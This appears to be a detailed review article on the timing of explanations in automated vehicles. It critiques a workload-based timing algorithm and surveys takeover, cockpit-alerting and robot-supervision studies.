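The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions matter. The least obvious value is 0.2, which gives an uninformed passenger who isn't searching for anything twice the load of an informed one. Before the car stops, this passenger may not know that anything unusual is coming, so it is hard to see what the extra load would consist of.

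### SEEV as a clock

The full SEEV model has four terms, but the green-light scenario is short and has only one area of interest. Bairy and Fränzle therefore treat salience and effort as constant and merge them into a single number, $c$. The probability that the passenger pays attention, which here means searching for the cause, becomes

$$P(A) = Ex \cdot V + c$$

Value, $V$, is constant too, so only expectancy, $Ex$, changes. It grows at a constant rate from the last time the passenger heard an explanation or looked around. In an invented example where $c$ is 0.1 and each second adds 0.05 to $Ex \cdot V$, the chance of searching is 10% at the start, 35% after five seconds and 60% after ten. It would reach 100% after 18 seconds, so a program also needs an upper limit.

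This version differs greatly from the model that Wickens and colleagues tested on pilots, because it has only one area and so does not predict how people divide their gaze. The passenger in the game has no phone, film or conversation to attend to instead. The good fits from cockpits and driving simulators are therefore not evidence for this version. To get from attention to workload, Bairy and Fränzle rely on Kantowitz (2000), who concluded that even simple models of attention are enough to predict workload.

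### Working backwards

The algorithm finds the best moment by backward induction, which starts at the event and works back to the present. The choice in the last second is easy to evaluate because nothing follows it. One second earlier, the algorithm compares speaking immediately with staying silent and then making the best choice in the last second, which it has already evaluated. It repeats this comparison for each earlier second until it reaches the present.

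In symbols, let $k$ be the time of the event, $n$ the current second, and $p$ the chance that the passenger doesn't need an explanation. The lowest expected workload from second $n$ onwards, $M_n^k$, is

$$M_n^k = p\,w_0 + (1-p)\,E_n^k$$

where $w_0$ is the workload when no explanation is needed and $E_n^k$ is the workload when one is. The second of these is the cheaper of two options:

$$E_n^k = \min \begin{cases} C + (k-n)\,a \\ P_n\,(M_0^{k-n} + 0.4) + (1-P_n)\,(M_{n+1}^{k} + 0.2) \end{cases}$$

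The top line is the penalty for speaking now, which is $C = 0.3$ for the explanation itself plus $a = 0.1$ for each second left before the event. The bottom line is the penalty for staying silent another second. With probability $P_n$ the passenger searches, which adds 0.4 and resets expectancy to its starting level, marked by the subscript 0. Otherwise the second adds 0.2 and the game moves on to second $n+1$.

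The printed formula seems to contain an error. After a search, $k-n$ seconds remain, as many as before, so searching takes no time. At the start ($n = 0$), a search would return the game to where it began, so the value on the left of the equation would also appear on the right. Bairy and Fränzle may have meant $k-n-1$.

### Six seconds by hand

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 paper gives values for $p$, $c$, $V$ or the growth of expectancy, so nobody can recompute the results from the papers alone. A simplified case still shows how the method works. Suppose the passenger never searches, the need for an explanation has an 18% chance of disappearing each second, and its disappearance carries no penalty. The car must speak at the time of the event if it hasn't already. The 18% is an invented value that happens to give the published answer.

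The calculation starts in the top row, at the event, and each row uses the better result from the row above:

| Seconds left | Speak now | Stay silent for another second | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | – | Speak |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.2 + 0.82 × 0.300 = 0.446 | Speak |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.2 + 0.82 × 0.400 = 0.528 | Speak |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.2 + 0.82 × 0.500 = 0.610 | Speak |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.2 + 0.82 × 0.600 = 0.692 | Stay silent |
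| 5 | 0.800 | 0.2 + 0.82 × 0.692 = 0.767 | Stay silent |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.2 + 0.82 × 0.767 = 0.829 | Stay silent |

A car six seconds from the event starts in the bottom row. It stays silent for three seconds, then speaks if the passenger still needs the explanation. The expected workload is 0.829, about 8% less than if the car spoke at once. With four seconds left, speaking immediately would add only 0.008 to the expected workload, so a timing error of a second hardly matters in this example.

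The car waits only because the need for an explanation might disappear, in which case it never has to give one. If $p$ were zero, each second of silence would add a penalty of at least 0.2 and avoid only the 0.1 penalty for an informed passenger, so the car should always speak immediately. If the event is ten seconds away, the need remains after seven seconds of waiting only 25% of the time ($0.82^7$), so the car would say nothing in three rides out of four.

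That may be sensible for a slight slowdown, but it is a strange basis for timing the green-light message, since a passenger is unlikely to work out the reason for a stop before the car has stopped. The formula also leaves out the original reasons against speaking early, which were that passengers can't yet tell what the message refers to and may forget it. In the formula, an explanation works equally well whenever it comes, and an early one only adds 0.1 for every extra second. The count stops at the event, although the passengers at the green light do most of their searching afterwards.

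### The published times

Bairy and Fränzle report these results in their 2024 paper, using values they do not disclose. The last column, which is not from the paper, is 0.3 for the explanation plus 0.1 for each second between the explanation and the event.

| Event in | Explain after | Lead time | Reported workload | 0.3 + 0.1 × lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2 s | 0 s | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.4 | 0.4 |
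| 4 s | 2 s | 2 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 s | 2 s | 3 s | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 s | 4 s | 3 s | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 s | 5 s | 3 s | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 s | 6 s | 3 s | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 s | 7 s | 3 s | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For any event between 6 and 15 seconds away, the best time to explain is three seconds before it, which Bairy and Fränzle stress is neither as early nor as late as possible. When the event is 16 seconds away or more, the algorithm schedules two explanations, at two seconds after the start and three seconds before the event. The printed formula doesn't show how the second explanation arises, because it includes no further choice for the car after the first.

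The last two columns agree everywhere except at five seconds, where the 0.5 may be a misprint. Their agreement shows that the reported workload is measured only from the moment the car speaks and excludes any earlier waiting or searching.

This changes how to interpret the results. The bottom row reports a workload of 0.6, compared with 1.3 for an immediate explanation, but the 0.6 excludes the seven seconds of silence beforehand, which add at least 0.2 per second. If the passenger still needs the explanation, the total is at least 2.0. Waiting can still be the better policy on average, but only if the need disappears often enough, and the reported figures don't show how often it does.

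The hand calculation doesn't match the published times for events two to four seconds away. It would have the car speak at once if the event is two or three seconds away, and after one second if it is four seconds away. Another set of invented values gives all nine published times. It assumes that the need has a 34% chance of disappearing each second, that the chance of the passenger searching is zero for the first two seconds and 40% after that, and that a search adds to the workload but doesn't reset expectancy. Very different assumptions about the passenger can therefore lead to the same three-second answer. With the second set of values, a car ten seconds from the event would explain itself only about 5% of the time.

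### How far one cost moves the answer

Since the costs are guesses, it matters how much the answer depends on them. In the simplified case, there is a short rule for when the car should stop waiting. With $m$ seconds left and a cost of $w$ for each second of silence, it should speak as soon as

$$p\,\bigl(C + a(m-1)\bigr) \le w - a$$

The left side is what the car can expect to save by waiting one more second, which is the chance that the need disappears multiplied by the cost of explaining a second later. The right side is the price of that second: the load on an uninformed passenger minus the load on an informed one. With the values from the hand calculation, the car speaks three seconds before the event. Changing one value at a time gives:

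| Change | Best lead time |
|---|---|
| None | 3 s |
| Silence costs 0.15 a second instead of 0.2 | 0 s |
| Silence costs 0.25 a second instead of 0.2 | 6 s |
| The explanation costs 0.4 instead of 0.3 | 2 s |
| Each second afterwards costs 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 11 s |
| The need has a 9% chance of disappearing instead of 18% | 9 s |

Changing the penalty for silence by 0.05 moves the best moment from three seconds to six, or to the moment of the event. No experiment has measured this penalty, and researchers would struggle to detect such a small difference with a questionnaire after a ride. The exact figures would change if the passenger could search, but the three-second result depends on penalties that researchers would have to know quite precisely.

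### Explaining in two parts

The 2023 version deals with cases where the information explaining a car's behavior becomes available gradually, as when the car slows for something that may be a cyclist or a deer. Bairy and Fränzle assume that half of the information is available from the start and the rest arrives halfway to the event. A partial explanation has a cost of 0.15, half that of a full one, and then 0.05 per second until the full information is available.

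If the event is up to nine seconds away, the car should skip the partial explanation and wait until it can give the full one. If it is ten or more seconds away, the car should give the partial explanation after two seconds and the full one three seconds before the event. With an event ten seconds away, the car identifies the cyclist with five seconds left, then waits two more seconds before giving the full explanation.

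This result depends heavily on the assumption that partial explanations add little load. The formula assumes that once the car has said "hazard ahead", the passenger carries a light, fixed load until the event. It leaves out the searching that a partial explanation can prompt. If some passengers responded by scanning the road, at 0.4 a second, the partial message might not be worth giving even at ten seconds.

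The reported workloads are again incomplete. For the partial explanation, they rise from 0.55 for an event ten seconds away to 0.80 for one 15 seconds away, which matches 0.15 plus 0.05 for every second until the event. This calculation uses the lower rate throughout, although the rate in the cost table rises to 0.1 once the full information is available. The paper gives a separate workload for each explanation but no total for both, so readers can't tell how much effort the partial explanation saves.

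Two rows also break the pattern. The full explanation has a reported workload of 0.3 for events five seconds away and 0.5 for events six seconds away, but the usual calculation gives 0.6 for both. The likely reason for the five-second value is that the car explains after two seconds, before the full information arrives at 2.5 seconds, so it can give only the partial explanation, which would have a workload of 0.3.

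### Fast enough for a car?

A car has to finish the calculation before the best moment passes. In Bairy and Fränzle's two-part version, the calculation took 0.08 seconds for an event 10 seconds away and 0.86 seconds for one 15 seconds away. The simpler 2024 version took less than one second for events up to 20 seconds away. Both are fast enough for use on the road, but computing time grows exponentially, so the researchers suggest calculating longer cases in advance or using a more efficient platform than MATLAB.

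For events 10 to 15 seconds away, each additional second multiplied the computing time by about 1.6. At that rate, an event 30 seconds away would take around 18 minutes. The slowness probably comes from the program rather than the method. A plain recursive program recalculates each value for every path that leads to it. The formula for a single explanation depends only on $k$ and $n$, which have about 500 possible combinations over 30 seconds, so a program that stored each value once calculated would finish almost instantly.

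### A game with colored coins

In 2025, Bairy and colleagues tested the timing on people. Seventeen visitors to a university shop in a city center, with an average age of 45, played a two-part computer game on a laptop. The players had to act during the game, whereas the passenger in the algorithm did not.

In the first part, players saw the name of a color and pressed the arrow key assigned to it, while a shaking arrow pointed another way to distract them. The average response took 1.2 seconds for the up key and 3.16 seconds for the down key.

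In the second part, players steered a figure between three lanes to collect coins. A color name appeared for two seconds, and players then had nine seconds to collect coins of that color before the next name appeared. The round lasted 85 seconds, enough for seven full cycles. The average reaction time was 2.58 seconds. Bairy and colleagues conclude that this average closely matches the algorithm's answer and that the study "validated the predicted 3s optimal timing window".

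The game couldn't confirm the best moment, because it never varied the lead time. The researchers would have had to give some players the color one second before they needed it, others three seconds before and others six, and compare how they did. The result suggests roughly how long people took to respond to a word, but it is equally consistent with any longer lead time, including five or ten seconds.

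The two numbers also measure different things. The algorithm's three seconds is the point where the guessed penalties for silence and explanation balance, and the formula doesn't include the time a person needs to understand a message. Slightly different guesses would have moved that point to zero or six seconds, so a reaction time of 2.58 seconds can't confirm it.

The 2.58 seconds is doubtful even as a measure of comprehension. Coins appeared at random, so a player who understood the word immediately might still have had to wait for a coin of the right color and steer towards it. The response itself can matter a lot, since a different arrow key changed the average by almost two seconds in the first part of the game. Because 2.58 seconds is also an average, some responses took longer. If the times were spread evenly around it, a message shown 2.58 seconds ahead would come too late about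 half the time.

The cues were also instructions rather than explanations. Matching an explanation to the scene outside probably takes longer than following an instruction, but a passenger saves time by not having to press anything. It is therefore hard to estimate from the game how long an explanation takes.

Players also filled in the NASA-TLX once, after the game. Bairy and colleagues report several correlations between its scales as evidence that timing affects workload. Since timing didn't vary, the correlations can't show this. The printed p-values don't fit the correlations either. The last column gives the usual two-sided p-value for a correlation of that size among 17 people:

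| Pair | Correlation | Printed p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand and effort | 0.49 | 0.0076 | 0.046 |
| Mental demand and performance | 0.39 | 0.0169 | 0.12 |
| Mental demand and frustration | 0.45 | 0.0145 | 0.07 |
| Effort and frustration | 0.47 | 0.0935 | 0.06 |
| Age and time pressure | −0.37 | 0.0797 | 0.14 |
| Age and frustration | −0.36 | 0.0795 | 0.16 |

Something is wrong with the printed figures even without the recalculation, because a correlation of 0.47 has a much higher p-value than one of 0.39 from the same players. Missing answers or a different statistical test could explain this, but the paper mentions neither. Only the first correlation would count as significant, and barely. People who found the game mentally demanding also put in more effort, which is not surprising.

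Later work from the same researchers cites the algorithm without testing it further. *Explain It for Safety*, a June 2026 paper by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, refers to it as a way to determine the best time to explain from a person's attention. The simulator user study they propose would test the paper's own approach, which uses explanations to reduce the risk of collisions.

### An inspectable method with a narrow goal

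The main advantage of the algorithm is that anyone can see why it chooses a moment for an explanation and can dispute a particular number. Readers can spot the small errors and missing values only because Bairy and Fränzle wrote the method as equations.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the alternative, in which a language model decides at each step whether the car should explain itself. The model receives the passenger's latest request, the car's current maneuver and a short description of the surroundings. It is instructed to explain only if the maneuver clearly conflicts with the request for a safety reason, as when the car slows down after the passenger has asked it to go faster.

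That system can take account of what the passenger wants, which the passenger in Bairy and Fränzle's model cannot express. But it has no costs to inspect and doesn't plan ahead. It judges the car's present action, and the description leaves out anything more than 50 metres away, which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in 3.6 seconds. A designer who wanted explanations two seconds earlier would have to rewrite the instructions and test the effect.

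The algorithm's more serious weakness is that it minimizes workload without rewarding a passenger's understanding of the car or appropriate trust in it. It assigns zero workload once the passenger no longer needs an explanation, whatever the reason. A passenger who looks around and wrongly concludes that the car has a broken sensor may therefore count as a success. The method suits a supervising driver even less, because it would count every look at the road in search of a cause as 0.4 units of harm.

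In *What to tell when?*, Rakow, Hajnorouzi and Bairy (2023) propose a broader goal. In their planned game, a system succeeds if it gives a person the information they need to achieve their own goals, with safety ahead of comfort. The person would initially be a driver, and the simulated driver would switch between modes. For example, a tired driver would react slowly, and one already keeping seven facts in mind would have trouble remembering five more.

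Adding all this makes the calculation harder, and Rakow and colleagues write that models in their earlier work "easily get too complex". They propose having software learn several simplified drivers from detailed psychological models and score each design against all of them. Designers would use the scores to compare versions of a system before building it, so the method wouldn't choose when a car speaks. They also expect results that are hard to combine, such as high workload for one simulated driver and a good mood for another. The paper describes a plan and has no results.

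### More than one passenger

The original algorithm serves one person, but a car often carries several. In *Modelling Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk on a planned dissertation, Bairy (2024) set out to study how additional people change the best time for both single explanations and explanations in several steps. The finished dissertation, *Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bairy, 2025), covers both extensions. Its stated aim is to reduce passengers' cognitive load while improving their trust and understanding, but the published formulas include only cognitive load.

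Several passengers can have different best times for a message, but they all hear the car's loudspeaker at the same moment, a conflict that doesn't arise in the single-person game. In the simplified case with two passengers, silence adds 0.2 a second to the first passenger's workload, and the best time to speak is three seconds before the event. The second passenger is more easily unsettled, so silence adds 0.25 a second, and the best time is six seconds before. If the need disappears for both at once and the car minimizes their combined workload, it should speak four seconds before the event, which is one second too early for the first passenger and two seconds too late for the second.

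Instead of adding the two workloads, a designer could protect the passenger with the higher one, or give more weight to a passenger who is anxious or new to automated cars. Separate messages through headphones or phones would avoid the compromise, but if the passengers are talking to each other, the first to hear the reason will probably pass it on.

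## Drivers, pilots and supervisors who may have to act

Unlike the simulated passenger in Bairy and Fränzle's algorithm, an operator may need the time an explanation takes for steering, braking or deciding which of several machines to help. A late explanation can do harm if the operator is still listening when it is time to act.

Extra information can also raise trust while making performance worse, so trust scores alone can lead designers to choose the worse version. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, summarize earlier research on operators under time pressure. When systems gave their reasoning as well as their plan and the expected outcome, operators trusted them more but had lower situation awareness and performed worse.

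### A takeover, second by second

In *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021) reviewed 25 simulator studies of takeovers. They divide a takeover into stages: noticing the request, stopping the current activity, getting hands and feet into position, rebuilding situation awareness, and becoming mentally ready to drive.

Other sources add figures for particular stages. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) collected times from earlier research to plan the experiment in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* DEKRA, the German vehicle inspection company, reports its own test in *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite a road study of how long drivers take to watch the road normally again.

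| Stage | Time after the request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 1.4–1.9 s | One study of 101 people, in Kim and colleagues |
| First steering or braking | 1.5–2.3 s | The same study |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.3–1.8 s | One study of 20 people, in Kim and colleagues |
| Hands on the wheel, ready to drive | 5.1 s | DEKRA |
| Hands and feet in place, takeover confirmed | 7–8 s | Wiehr and colleagues |
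| First glance at mirrors and instruments | 12–15 s | Wiehr and colleagues |
| Normal attention to the road | At least 15 s | Bazilinskyy and colleagues |
| Stable control of the car | About 40 s | Wiehr and colleagues |

The table leaves out understanding and deciding because no visible movement shows when they happen. They don't necessarily come before the action. In the study of 101 people, drivers who heard a sound took an average of 1.57 seconds to first look at the road and 1.54 seconds to first steer or brake. Many must have started to act almost as soon as they looked up, with little time to work out what was wrong.

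Drivers who take over quickly don't always drive well. Wiehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers had either five or seven seconds to take over. Those with five seconds reacted and decided faster but drove worse. Drivers also take longer when they have more time. In another experiment, they responded to an urgent alert in 2.3 seconds on average, but took 17 seconds when the car gave a series of increasingly urgent messages, perhaps partly because the first came with a countdown.

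Without a message, most people may not take over at all. In DEKRA's test, the car gradually drifted out of its lane without warning. Of 46 people, six took over late but just avoided leaving the lane completely, and the other 40 reacted too late or did nothing. Most had not recognized the drift as dangerous. In *From Awareness to Intent*, which also studied silent failures, drivers took over about 1.1 seconds sooner when they could see the problem than when they couldn't.

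Situation awareness seems to help drivers most at the start of a takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with higher awareness looked up and switched modes faster. For slower, more deliberate responses, awareness added little predictive value once spare mental capacity was taken into account. An explanation could therefore speed up the first glance by raising awareness but delay the decision by using up mental capacity.

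These figures limit how long a car's spoken explanation can be. Suppose that in seven seconds the car will reach a situation it can't handle, and the driver needs the last three to steer around an obstacle. "Take over" takes about a second to say, which leaves three seconds for the reason, or about seven words. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives drivers more time. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts bringing itself to a safe stop.

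### Advance notice and spoken reasons

If a car knows about a problem early enough, it can prepare the driver before asking for a takeover. Wiehr and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 23 people aged 21 to 29, who played a number puzzle on a tablet while the car drove towards a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the zone told them to take over. Each person experienced four versions:

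| Version | 30 s before the zone | 15 s before the zone | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | – | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Late reason | – | Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early notice | Notice of the coming request | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early notice and reason | Notice and the reason | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Participants clearly preferred an early notice to a beep alone. Adding a reason to the early notice improved its average rank by only 0.17, which was not significant (p = .648). Thirteen people ranked the combination first, but eight said it took too long or gave too much information.

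Ratings of time pressure differed significantly between the versions (F(3, 88) = 5.08). Wiehr and colleagues conclude that drivers felt more rushed with only a beep, but the averages suggest a different emphasis, because the early notice without a reason stands out from the other three versions. Adding the reason to the early notice brought time pressure almost back to the level of the late reason, although the paper reports no test of that difference.

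The length of the message may explain this. One explanation began with "Be alert to the erratic red car ahead", continued with speculation that its driver was ill or drunk, and ended with an instruction to take over before the construction zone. The English translation has 35 words, which would take about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate. Played after the beep, it would have filled nearly all of the 15 seconds available for the takeover, and the instruction would have started only after about 10 seconds. Participants knew that the beep meant they should take over, but one said of this version, "then I forgot because the explanation distracted me".

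The experiment shows what people preferred but not what helped them drive. Wiehr and colleagues recorded the takeovers on video but report no takeover times or measures of driving. They found no significant differences in trust or on the other workload scales, but they could easily have missed smaller effects because the pandemic forced them to stop before reaching the planned 48 participants.

A separate simulator experiment with 41 people did measure performance. In one version, the car asked the driver to watch the road 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing, then requested a takeover seven seconds later if it detected people crossing. In the other, it gave only the takeover request, five seconds before the crossing. Drivers responded faster to the request, kept a larger safety margin and reported lower workload when they got the early notice.

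In another drive, the car asked drivers to watch the road but then failed to request a takeover. They responded later than when the request came, and some did not respond at all. An early notice can therefore lead drivers to wait for a second message. An early notice can also be useful without giving a reason, since this one only told drivers to watch the road.

An early notice, like any early explanation, requires the car to predict the problem. Wiehr and colleagues estimate that to give 30 seconds' notice, the car must predict it from 300 to 800 metres away, which is realistic for a construction zone marked on a map.

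### Reasons given afterwards

The car can also wait to explain until the driver has taken over. In the 2018 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, 40 people each experienced three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. Half heard the reason about 14 seconds after each takeover request. These drivers felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers, but they did not trust or accept the system more.

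Their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks, while the other group's trust stayed the same. That may have been reasonable, since the explanation showed them something the car could not handle. The experiment can't show whether the lower trust was better calibrated.

Later papers sometimes overstate this experiment's findings. The reported outcomes were trust, acceptance and drivers' own sense of understanding, not situation awareness, but Schwammberger and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a timely explanation improves understanding of "the situation". The explanation also came too late to help drivers understand the road while taking over. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) states more generally that information given afterwards increases trust and can improve later driving, but Körber and colleagues' results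 do not support the claim about trust.

Explanations that come after the car acts may be more valuable when it overrules the driver. In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied 46 people in a simulator whose car blocked their control or took it away, then displayed a text message. Messages explaining why the car had intervened led to better understanding, more trust and more appropriate reliance than messages about who was now in control. Both kinds of message came after the intervention, so the study doesn't show that a late explanation is better than an early one, though an emergency often leaves no time for an early one.

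People's judgments of the intervention depended mainly on the driving scenario and only slightly on the text. A good explanation afterwards may help a driver understand a strange intervention without making it seem justified.

### Explaining unprompted or on request

A car could give the driver a short message and explain further only if asked, rather than deciding for itself when to explain. Taylor and colleagues tested this with 30 people in a simulator. A small humanoid robot beside the driver either gave the reason unprompted or waited for the driver to say "more information".

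The researchers also varied the robot's reliability. Everything it said was accurate for 15 drivers, while for the other 15, one of every three pieces of information about an event could be wrong. Drivers could refuse takeover requests, in which case the car avoided the obstacle by itself.

Drivers with the unreliable robots took over in 2.45 seconds, compared with 1.54 seconds for the other group (F(1, 28) = 4.80, p = .037). At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these drivers spent the extra time checking the road to see whether the robot was right. If so, inaccurate explanations can slow drivers even when the request to take over is justified.

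The robot's unprompted explanations made no significant difference to takeover time (p = .91). The researchers timed drivers from the end of "please take over", and the robot gave this instruction before the reason, so drivers could act while it was still talking. However, everyone drove with the unprompted version first, so practice could have made them faster on the second drive and hidden a real difference.

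The results for compliance are less convincing. Drivers in the unreliable group complied significantly less often with the on-demand robot (p = .035), but reliability made no significant difference with the unprompted one (p = .63). Taylor and colleagues conclude that unprompted explanations made it harder for drivers to develop appropriate trust, because people kept obeying a robot that gave them false information.

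But drivers refused only nine of the 240 requests. The published test statistics imply this distribution:

| Robot | Refusals, unreliable group | Refusals, reliable group |
|---|---|---|
| Explained unprompted | 3 | 2 |
| Explained on request | 4 | 0 |

Three more refusals across all the drives would have changed the result. Refusing was also not clearly the right decision, because the robot could be wrong about a detail when the car did need help with fog or construction.

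Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for an explanation, and only three asked about more than four events. Drivers reported more effort with the on-demand robot, and some said that having to ask could be dangerous under time pressure. Eighteen preferred the unprompted version. Explaining on request therefore seems better suited to quiet periods than to takeovers.

More information can also encourage drivers to leave the car in control for longer. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers who received more information about a stopped car took control an average of 9.9 seconds after it appeared, compared with 8.0 seconds for those who received less. The better informed drivers got their message at about 7.5 seconds, so they waited more than two seconds after it before taking control. The message for the less informed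 drivers came at about 9 seconds, so on average they took control about a second before it. Waiting longer was sensible if the automation could handle the stopped car, but risky otherwise.

### How cockpits rank and hold back alerts

Aviation already has rules for which messages can interrupt a busy operator. The US Federal Aviation Administration's standard for large aircraft, section 25.1322 of its airworthiness rules, divides crew alerts into three levels. Europe's standard is very similar.

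| Level | What the crew needs to do | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once and respond at once | Red |
| Caution | Notice at once and respond later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Be aware, and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. If several occur together, the system must be able to rank them by priority.

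The agency's guidance, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), also covers when to hold back an alert, such as when the crew could cause a hazard by responding to it or being distracted by it. The Airbus A320, for example, holds back many less urgent alerts from 80 knots on the takeoff run until it reaches 1,500 feet, and again from 800 feet on the approach until it has slowed to 80 knots on the runway. If the fault is still there afterwards, the alert appears.

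Pilots' workload is only one reason to withhold minor alerts during takeoff. At high speed, stopping on the runway can be more dangerous than taking off with a minor fault, so an accurate alert could prompt pilots to stop when they should continue. Similarly, a supervising driver who hears during a merge that the lane markings are unclear may grab the wheel when it would be safer to let the car finish.

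Regulators also limit pilots' own conversation. The US "sterile cockpit" rule bars airline crews from non-essential conversation and duties while taxiing, taking off or landing, and during most other flight below 10,000 feet.

A rule for explanations can't simply copy these rules, because an alert depends mostly on the state of the aircraft. Low oil pressure calls for the same alert whether or not the pilot has already seen the gauge. But the need for an explanation depends on what the operator knows, such as whether a driver has already seen the ambulance.

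Designers can also set alert rules in advance and test them against a list of faults and phases of flight. Phase of flight is a rough but reliable substitute for measuring the pilot's attention, since every takeoff is demanding. A car could similarly hold back non-urgent explanations while the driver is merging or crossing a junction, and it would not need an eye tracker. It would still need a separate rule for explanations about the merge itself.

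### Supervising several machines

A person who supervises several robots or remote vehicles may be busy with one when another needs attention. Robotics researchers often estimate how many similar machines one person can manage with

$$N = \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{help}}} + 1$$

where $T_{\text{alone}}$ is how long a machine can work unattended and $T_{\text{help}}$ is how long it takes to help it. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the machines never need help at the same time.

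In an invented example, each robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. The supervisor spends 12 of those 20 seconds finding out what went wrong. One supervisor can manage at most $60/20 + 1 = 4$ robots. If a 4-second explanation replaces the 12-second search, help takes 12 seconds and the limit rises to 6. But if the supervisor doesn't trust the explanation and searches anyway, help takes 24 seconds and the limit falls to 3.5. Explanations therefore save time only if they are reliable enough for the supervisor to act on.

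The most useful part of a message may be how long the problem can wait. Suppose Robot 1 and Robot 2 each need 15 seconds of help, which must be finished within 40 seconds for Robot 1 and 20 seconds for Robot 2. A supervisor who helps Robot 1 first will finish with Robot 2 after 30 seconds, 10 seconds too late. Helping Robot 2 first meets both deadlines. The message "Robot 2 is blocked and needs help within 20 seconds" lets the supervisor choose the right order, whereas a detailed description of the obstacle alone does not.

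Remote supervisors also lack some cues that people in a car have. They can't feel the vehicle brake, and a camera may not show what made it stop. The message has to identify the machine as well as the problem, because the supervisor may be looking at another machine. Eye movements don't reliably show what the supervisor needs, since the people interviewed for the Attune study switched between robots for very different reasons.

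Research on messages for remote operators has focused more on form than on timing. The 2024 work on takeover requests combines speech with visual icons for people controlling drones. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues compare styles of explanation for updates from remote robots during a mission, and use language models to generate them. A designer could combine a good style with a rule for when to interrupt, but the rule would have to account for what all the machines are doing.

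### Who needs which explanation

Sometimes the person who needs to act is in another vehicle. *Explain It for Safety*, the 2026 paper by Schwammberger and colleagues, describes a car that suddenly faces an obstacle and can avoid it only by moving into the path of an oncoming vehicle. Explaining this to the passengers doesn't make the maneuver safer, but a message to the oncoming vehicle might, if that vehicle can move aside.

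The paper defines a conflict as a situation in which either party could achieve its goals if it controlled both vehicles, but no course of action achieves the goals of both. It proposes that engineers work through four steps while designing the car:

1. Identify outcomes that would make the situation safe enough, such as the oncoming vehicle moving to the edge of its lane.
2. Describe the other road users the car might meet, including their goals, beliefs and possible actions.
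3. Work out which of them would still create too much risk without an explanation.
4. Check whether a perfect explanation would change their behavior enough.

If even a perfect explanation would not reduce the risk enough, the engineers need a different safety measure. An oncoming automated vehicle certified to help others would probably make room once it received a message about the obstacle, but an uncertified one might not act on the message.

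The method also separates instructions from descriptions of the problem. The choice depends on whether one party is in a position to direct the other. For a cyclist about to ride into the car's path, Schwammberger and colleagues prefer "Don't merge!" to a sentence explaining that the car can't stop in time. In the obstacle example, passengers might hear a few words during the maneuver, and regulators could receive a detailed report later.

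The perfect explanation in the fourth step is the method's weak point on timing. The engineers assume at first that the car can deliver it instantly and that the recipient can take it in without difficulty. They are supposed to replace these assumptions with realistic requirements later, but in an emergency, whether the explanation works may depend on how long it takes to speak and understand. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people.

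*Explainability in Automated Driving* distinguishes between cases where the car's behavior surprises the driver and cases where something in the scene does, such as a cyclist. In the first case the driver needs to know what the car is doing, and in the second it may be enough to point out the cyclist.

### An order for urgent messages

When an operator has to act within seconds, the system can reasonably give the instruction first, then a short reason if there is time, and the full explanation afterwards. If a car can predict the problem, it can alert the driver early to watch the road, before giving the instruction.

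The best evidence for starting with the instruction comes from a 2014 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, described in a review by Kim and colleagues. As drivers took over, some saw a red area projected onto the road to mark the danger, which gave them the reason for the takeover. Others saw a green area marking where they should drive. A quarter of the drivers shown the red area braked to a stop without changing lanes, while none of those shown the green area did. Those shown the red area also failed to check the lane beside them when they changed lanes. The color could account for part of the difference, because red may have encouraged drivers to stop regardless of what it marked.

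The instruction should also include a sound. In one of the reviewed studies, people playing a game on a tablet took 6.91 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 2.24 seconds to an auditory one. More urgent wording also led to faster responses in that study, but drivers responded to fewer of the requests and kept their lane less well afterwards.

Evidence that a short reason helps is mixed. In a 2017 experiment by Forster and colleagues, adding speech to a beep led the 17 drivers to put their hands on the wheel faster, but they looked up no sooner. Kim and colleagues give "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon" as an example of this kind of message. It contains both a reason and an instruction, so either could have made the difference. In another study, adding a picture of hands holding a steering wheel to an auditory request slowed the average response from 4.32 to 4.88 seconds.

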